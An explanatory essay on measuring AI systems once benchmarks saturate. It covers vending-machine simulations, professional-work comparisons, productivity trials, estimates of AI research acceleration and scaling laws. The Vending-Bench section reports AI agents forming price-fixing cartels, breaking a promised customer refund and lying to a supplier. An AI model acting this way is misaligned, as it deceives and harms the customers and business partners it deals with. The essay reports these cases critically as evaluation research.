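Earnings must still have a maximum, because one machine has a limited number of simulated customers, who will pay only so much for a drink. Nobody knows exactly what that maximum is. Developers can raise it by simulating a larger business, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists recent tests in which an agent runs a supermarket or up to four online stores with a shared warehouse.

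In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine in the same market, and they can email each other, trade goods and send money. In a round on July 24, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller and reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent.

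Competition makes the final balance harder to interpret, because the Arena is not a zero-sum game. The agents can all do well if they all keep prices high, but none of them makes money on drinks if they undercut each other until drinks sell for $1.50. Three skilled competitors could therefore finish with less money than three poor ones, and balances from rounds with different opponents aren't comparable.

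A high balance can also come from cheating. Andon Labs' instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay it because "every dollar matters". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

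Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it still joined price cartels, though less often. Restraint may partly explain its lower score, in which case the benchmark penalizes behaviour most employers would want.

Real customers who don't get their refunds can complain, sue or shop elsewhere, but simulated customers can do so only if the programmer has thought of it. Real customers and suppliers also create other problems that a simulation may lack. Futurism describes an AI agent that ran a real vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. This happened before the newer models' results on Vending-Bench 2, so it doesn't show how those models would do in a real shop.

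### Professional work judged blind

Professionals can also judge models' work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor in the right place.

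An expert in the same occupation grades each task by looking at the request and comparing unlabelled work by a model and a professional. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons on a public subset of 220 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and its *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include GDPval.

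As long as GDPval compares models with professionals, the win rate can't exceed 100%, and scores bunch together near the top as they do on any fixed test. Two models rated 800 and 1,000 Elo points above the professionals would beat them in 99.0% and 99.7% of comparisons, but the better model would beat the other 76% of the time. The ceiling is probably below 100%, since two experts agree on only 71% of comparisons and even consistently better work would sometimes lose. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval still has no upper limit, because evaluators could replace the professionals with stronger and stronger models.

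Artificial Analysis makes such direct comparisons in its office-work test, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses GDPval's tasks but AI judges. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 is fifth with 1830. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the test doesn't reliably separate these models even though its scale has no maximum. The models may be equally good at office work, or the tasks may leave little room for better work to stand out, since a stage plan with everything in the right place, for example, is hard to improve except in appearance.

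The rating can also fall when a more capable model does less work on a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, which may explain its lower score. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index in version 4.0. Version 5.0 of the index no longer includes it.

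### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger pieces of work. It contains 240 projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

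In the first results, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many agents submitted unfinished work or files that wouldn't open, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement probably came from the new setup. A second agent now reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer accepts it or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the others.

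Scores on the Remote Labor Index have far more room to rise than scores on GDPval, but they also have a maximum of 100%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore publish Elo ratings as well, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. If two models both complete a project, the evaluators choose the better result, so a model can keep gaining points after it passes the professionals.

Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, the index leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client.

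| Test | Score | Maximum | Judge | Work above the judge's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Original pay for completed jobs | $1 million | Engineers' tests and the original manager's choices | Better code earns nothing extra, and a better choice than the manager's counts as wrong |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Final balance | Unknown, but simulated demand is limited | The simulation | Earns more only if the simulation responds to it |
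| GDPval | Wins and ties against professionals | 100%, or none if models are rated against each other | Experts, or AI judges in Artificial Analysis' version | May lose to work whose quality is easier to see |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a client would accept | 100%, or none for its Elo rating | Three human evaluators | Counts as one success, and extra quality matters only for the rating |

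### Polish and hidden faults

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original GDPval study and stood out for the appearance of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when it was prompted to check its work carefully, including the layout of each page. Clients care about layout, so rewarding it isn't necessarily a mistake, but good presentation can also hide faults that a judge would need more time or skill to find.

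One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. It set the agent's threshold so that the agent accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as people had, roughly 3%. On newer models, the agent accepted far more than people did, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work compared with 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This gives some support for using AI judges to rate models, as Artificial Analysis does, but not for using them to measure how much work a model can do to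 a client's standard.

As models improve, human judges may run into the same problem. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had at most 20 minutes to decide whether a project was acceptable. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but most of the early failures were easy to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. These changes help only as long as some evaluator can find the faults. Real payments have the same weakness, because a client may pay in full for a report with a serious mistake that nobody notices.

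### When the work gets cheap

If AI makes a kind of work cheap, a model that does it will earn less. Suppose a model completes 40 projects that sell for $200 each and earns $8,000. Other AI systems then learn to do the same work, and the price falls to $10 per project. A better model completes those 40 projects and 40 harder ones that sell for $150 each. It earns $400 + $6,000 = $6,400, which is 20% less than the first model earned, although it completes twice as many projects.

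SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index avoid this by keeping the original prices, so the same work always earns the same score. After a few years, though, the score no longer reflects what anyone would pay. The prices also aren't a good guide to how hard the work is for AI. Projects that took people longer generally cost more, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to complete them.

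Mazeika and colleagues also measure the fall in cost directly, with a figure they call autoflation. For each project they take the cheapest acceptable result, whether from a freelancer or an AI system:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest method for each project) / (total cost using only freelancers)

Suppose three projects cost $200, $300 and $500 from freelancers, and an AI system can complete only the first, for $10. The cheapest way to get all three costs $10 + $300 + $500 = $810, and autoflation is 19%. If AI could later complete all three for a total of $20, autoflation would be 98%.

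This measure rises as AI makes work cheaper, so it avoids the problem with earnings. But it can't exceed 100%, and halving the AI's cost again, from $20 to $10, would add only one percentage point. It also doesn't rise when AI does better work at the same cost. To keep it informative, evaluators would have to add projects that are still expensive.

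## The case for measuring productivity

GDPval and the vending-machine simulations test what an AI system can do largely by itself. Another approach is to measure how much more people produce when they use the system. A worker's or a company's output has no upper limit, so better models can always score higher. Productivity is also what most buyers want from AI, and it matters more to the rest of the economy than any exam score.

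The basic quantity is uplift, which is output with AI divided by output without it. A team that would finish 10 projects a month without AI and finishes 15 with it has an uplift of 1.5, a 50% increase. Nobody observes both numbers for the same month, since the team either had AI or didn't. "Output" is also ambiguous, because it can mean time saved on a task, the amount each worker produces, or the value users get from it, and these can differ widely.

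### Time saved and value gained

METR (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day. She produces four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and each takes her an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33% (8/6). Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50% (12/8). If she chooses her tasks sensibly, the uplift in value lies somewhere between. For example, if the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises 41%, from 4 to 5.66.

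The gap widens as AI makes one kind of work faster. If a pull request took five hours without AI and takes one with it, the three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might have an AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. The dashboard counts as a week saved, even if the project would have been almost as good without it.

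### Two trials and a vanishing comparison group

The cleanest way to estimate what people would produce without AI is to decide at random when they may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and when AI was allowed they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

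Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is now only of historical interest. But the gap of about 40 points between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because many productivity figures are self-reported.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4% less. Both 95% intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

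One participant admitted avoiding any issue that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 10% when the real saving is 50%. As models improve, more tasks resemble the last two, so the bias grows along with the effect the trial is meant to measure.

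Timing the work has become harder too. Developers who give a task to an agent often do something else while they wait, and then can't say how long the task took them.

### Twice the code, few extra users

Company records avoid the problem of recruitment, since nobody has to give anything up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The share of changes later reversed did not rise.

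People can meet a target like this by cutting their work into smaller pieces, but here the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. How much of the doubling AI caused is less clear. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control for other changes at the company. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times the old level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so this comparison can't show whether AI caused it. AI therefore raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level.

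The extra code had to be reviewed, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. A steady rate of reversals makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it is weak evidence against slower damage when fewer people are looking for it. Monthly spending on the main AI tool also rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests rose about 1.7 times.

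In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked code further along the path to its users. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted successive AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, as a multiple of their output without the tools.

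| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the last figure leaves out unattended agents, which can't release software themselves. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall on four app marketplaces, but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

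These results are more consistent than they first seem. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come in the middle of the table, and the company's 2.09 is close to the 2.5 there. They didn't measure what reached customers. Before new code reaches users, people still have to review it, test it and decide what to release, and most of them do this at roughly the old speed. Some of the new code is also worth less, because developers spend part of the time they save on things they would once have skipped. Faster programming also doesn't give the public more time to use apps. Still, flat downloads don't prove that the company's extra work was wasted, because the marketplaces don't include software that businesses build for themselves or sell directly to other businesses.

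### The bottleneck

Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain in one part of a job shrinks in the whole. If AI makes a share p of the job s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 60% of a job tenfold. The whole job then goes 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17, times as fast. Speeding up that 60% a hundredfold raises the figure to 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or 2.46. The overall speed-up can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, because the other 40% takes as long as before.

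A model that is ten times faster at its part of the work therefore adds only 13% to the speed of the whole, and any later improvement in the same part adds less than 2%. METR's second trial had intervals more than 20 points wide, so it could not have detected a change that small. Productivity has no maximum in principle, but it can level off like scores on a saturated test while the models keep improving. It can also start rising again without warning. If AI learns to do half of the remaining work and speeds that up tenfold as well, p rises to 80% and the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast.

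The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In reality people can sometimes substitute, for example by running ten quick experiments when they would once have thought hard about one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a more general version from economics:

uplift = [p × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0 no substitution is possible, and the formula reduces to the one above. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. If the same value applied to the job in the example, a tenfold speed-up would give an uplift of 2.5, a hundredfold speed-up would give 3.2, and no speed-up could raise it above 3.4. This limit disappears only when σ is 1 or more.

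### How fast AI research is going

AI companies have a particular interest in their own researchers' productivity, because faster research leads to better models, which may speed up research again. The easiest way to measure workers' productivity is to survey them. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

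Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

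Counting output avoids asking for opinions, but someone still has to decide what the output is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that the median employee in a staff poll claimed a fourfold gain. The company calls the code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

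Kwa tries to turn the eightfold increase in code into a more useful number. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, σ = 1 gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. Allowing for AI being less help with the most important code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a very rough estimate from METR's first trial, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Research also needs computing power, so one formula that Kwa cites raises the uplift to the power of 0.55. With this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast.

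Kwa argues that σ must be at least 0.5 in AI research. If σ were 0 and coding were half the job, Anthropic's code output could at most have doubled. If σ were as low as 0.3, an hour of coding would have to produce over 100 times as much as before. This argument depends on researchers writing only code that is worth their time. If much of the new code is for things like dashboards, σ could be lower. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

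Epoch AI uses language models to estimate how long work would have taken without AI. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of their working days, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could have done that much in a day by hand. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

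The most direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. In the fullest attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

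METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The method is also somewhat circular, because the index is built from benchmarks, which a measure of productivity might have replaced. If those benchmarks saturate and nobody adds harder ones, it will become more difficult to tell how fast research is going.

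The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, reads the report as showing that it already has. The index alone can't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold of 2, because the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

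### Telling one model from another

Most of these studies measure the effect of AI in general, while a benchmark is supposed to show which model is better. He and colleagues looked for an extra gain among AI users after each of three Claude releases. They found no significant effect, although people at the time regarded two of the three as large advances. The new models may still have been better, because the records don't show who used which model, and by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. The company also took ten months to double its output. A productivity study that takes this long will often describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

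METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8/4.4). Participants had less reason to refuse because nobody had to work without AI, and they couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best because everyone had the same task.

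Opus 4.6 is the baseline for comparing later models. If a later model proved 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, multiplying the two ratios would make it 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. This works only if the ratios stay much the same across tasks and from the first hour to the last, which can't be checked with a single task. A fixed task also has the kind of ceiling that measuring productivity was meant to avoid, because a script can be made only so fast. METR would then have to find a harder task and pay people to spend another eight hours on it for each new comparison.

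## The case for scaling laws as a measure

METR's pilot compared two models by how long people needed with each one to reach the same result. Scaling laws allow the same kind of comparison between the models themselves. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to a resource such as compute, number of agents or time. Evaluators run each system with several amounts of the resource and compare the curves, whereas an ordinary benchmark gives one score per system.

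Suppose two models both solve 98% of a test's tasks when they can spend $100 on each. The test no longer separates them at that budget, but it may at smaller ones. If the first model reaches 90% with $1 per task and the second needs $20, the second costs 20 times as much at that level. This ratio has no maximum, because a later model might reach 90% for a cent.

### Compute in board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase. Doubling the compute is therefore worth 500 × log₁₀(2), or 151 points, which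 means winning 70% of matches against the old version. (Jones rounds this to two thirds.)

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relation in Connect Four and Pentago. If players A and B have had training compute C_A and C_B, and each uses a network of the best size for its budget, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

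The exponent α is the number of Elo points per tenfold increase, divided by 400. It is 0.55 (220 points) in both of their games and about 1.25 in Hex.

This formula gives how much more compute a weaker player, B, needs to match a stronger one, A. If A takes 75% of the points, its odds are 3 to 1, and B has to multiply its compute by 3^(1/α), which is 2.4 in Hex and 7.4 in Connect Four. If A leads by 400 rating points, B needs 6.3 times as much compute in Hex and 66 times as much in Connect Four. The same rating gap can therefore represent very different increases in compute.

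A player can also use more compute during the match to search through more possible moves. Jones found that a player trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much compute during the match. A rating therefore means little unless the evaluator states both compute budgets.

The curves level off at perfect play. In Connect Four, the trend ended once players were within 10 points of a program that never makes a mistake. Below that limit, Jones could predict results on large Hex boards from results on small ones, but the slope in Hex is more than twice the slope in the other two games. Neumann and Gros don't know whether the games or the network designs explain the difference. They also found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a perfect player poorly predicted how its playing strength would grow.

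### Teams of agents

For language models, the resource can be the number of agents that work together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used six benchmarks, with nine models on four of them and eight on the other two. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In centralized teams, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debate each other. Hybrid teams have both a coordinator and some direct discussion. Every team had about the same total reasoning budget as the single agent, so adding agents left less for each.

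| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, from worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
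| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis gained most from using multiple agents because they could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

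Mistakes spread most in independent teams, because nobody checks an answer before it goes into the final result. Kim and colleagues give an "error amplification" of 17.2 for these teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how many times more wrong answers a team gives. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed.

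Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict the success rate from the model, the task and the team. On combinations left out of the fit, it explained 37% of the variation. A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of teamwork added little. But the full formula picked the best design in 87% of cases, compared with 20% for random choice. The left-out combinations came from the same six benchmarks, however, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task is much harder.

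Predictions are more accurate when only the team size changes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates how many independent agents a team is equivalent to, using the same correction for correlated answers that Kohli applied to panels of judges. On hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation between agents' answers was about 0.85 after debate, so five agents were equivalent to 1.14 independent agents and thirty to 1.17. Trials with up to five agents predicted the results for up to thirty with an average error of at most 12%. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, thirty agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents if they debated and about 6 if they revised their answers without seeing each other's. The agents were mostly small open models. The trials would have to be repeated for each new task, but they take little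 compute.

### When another agent costs more than it adds

Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grows faster than the team:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, four agents take about 36 turns and five take about 51. The fifth agent adds 15 turns, about twice as many as a single agent needs for the whole task. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each have too little left for reasoning.

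In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) got useful work from far larger teams of agents because they fixed the time and let the total cost grow. The agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. On pandoc, a document converter, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. The agents chose their own tasks and had no central coordinator that might have become a bottleneck.

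These results can show when to stop adding agents. Going from one agent to 128 is seven doublings and gained 17.05 percentage points, or 2.44 per doubling. Suppose the gain was the same at each doubling, each point is worth $100, and each agent costs $10. Agent number n then adds

2.44 × log₂(n / (n − 1)) points

Each extra agent costs $10. The 35th agent adds 0.102 points, worth $10.20, but the 36th adds 0.099 points, worth $9.90, and every agent after that also adds less than it costs. A team of 128 would still make a profit of $435 on its 127 extra agents, which bring in $1,705 and cost $1,270, but a team of 35 would make about $910 on its extra agents. Someone with a tight deadline might still prefer the larger team, since 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while eight agents took an hour and a half to do the same.

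### How much depends on the team's design

A curve for team size describes one particular way of organising the work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each serve a different person but share a resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that handled everyone's requests, in 77 scenarios of four types. The teams did worse in all four types. With a shared computing budget, for instance, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%.

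As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

Better instructions could reverse the result. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70.5% of urgent patients and the coordinator with 84.3%. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book every urgent patient that day, to act on what they heard from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call, the teams reached 95.3%. A scaling law fitted to the teams' results under the original instructions would have wrongly predicted that the coordinator would do better.

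Training also affects how much a model gains from working in a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to manage up to eight specialists, and rewarded the team for its joint result. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a team of nine. The same set-up lowered the scores of two models without this training on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. Most of the trained model's gain came from using more tokens, since a single agent with an equal number achieved about four fifths of it. But the team reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

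### Performance over time

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) uses working time as the resource. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and formal mathematics, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. They can submit their work repeatedly, get feedback from a hidden evaluation and try to improve it. The researchers collected about 38,000 hours of work and found that each model's average score follows a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale:

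S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is when the model reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises.

Scores at three times are enough to work out all three parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. These scores give a ceiling of 54.3, a half-way time of about 50 minutes and a β of 1.06. The formula then predicts 51.3 after 12 hours, which is what the model scored.

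Across the five models tested, the log-sigmoid curve accounts for an average of 99.8% of the variation in the average score over time (R² = 0.998). Many S-shaped curves would fit well, though, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps in individual runs. Three rival curves had typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid also did well at forecasting, which is a harder test. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point.

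Comparing how long agents take to reach the same score shows differences that final scores don't. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, about what GPT-5.4 scored after 12 (39.3). It reached that level about six times as fast, but its final score was only 1.3 times as high. The agents also seem to learn from their work. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

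However, a sigmoid also has a ceiling, and short runs can't locate it precisely. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8, 42.1 and 46.3 after two, four and eight hours, which gives an estimated ceiling of about 56. If its eight-hour score had been half a point lower, the estimate would have been about 52. Claude Opus 4.8's ceiling lies between those two figures, so these three scores can't show which model would do better with unlimited time. Fitting all the data would help, but the researchers treat the fitted ceiling, S_max, as a description of the period they tested and not as an absolute limit.

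*EdgeBench*'s best-known result is that learning speed doubles about every three months. The paper defines learning speed as the number of points a model gains in two hours, and measures it on 18 tasks where the models made similar first attempts. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

This trend can't continue for long on a test scored out of 100. The models' first attempts averaged about 7 points, so no model could gain more than about 93. A model that gains 30 points in two hours could double that gain only once, and the trend would then seem to slow however fast the models were improving. Measuring the time needed to reach a fixed score would avoid this problem, because that time can keep halving for much longer.

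A scaling curve can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the most efficient size. But total token use kept rising with team size, and tokens per agent don't show whether the application works. If four agents use 480,000 tokens and eight use 800,000, the larger team uses fewer per agent (100,000 instead of 120,000) but two thirds more in total. It is more efficient only if the extra tokens produce a better application or save enough time.

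### Comparison with organisations

Comparing AI systems with one expert is a poor measure of what they can do once they work in large teams. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally describe artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. This standard is much higher than an individual human baseline, and it suggests measuring a system by how many people it would take, and how long they would need, to match its results.

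No current scaling test comes close to the size of a year's work by a hundred people. That work takes about 200,000 hours, roughly 3,500 times the average of 57.2 hours that human experts need for an *EdgeBench* task. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges but sometimes break down, so a curve fitted to tasks as short as *EdgeBench*'s is weak evidence about the work of a whole company.

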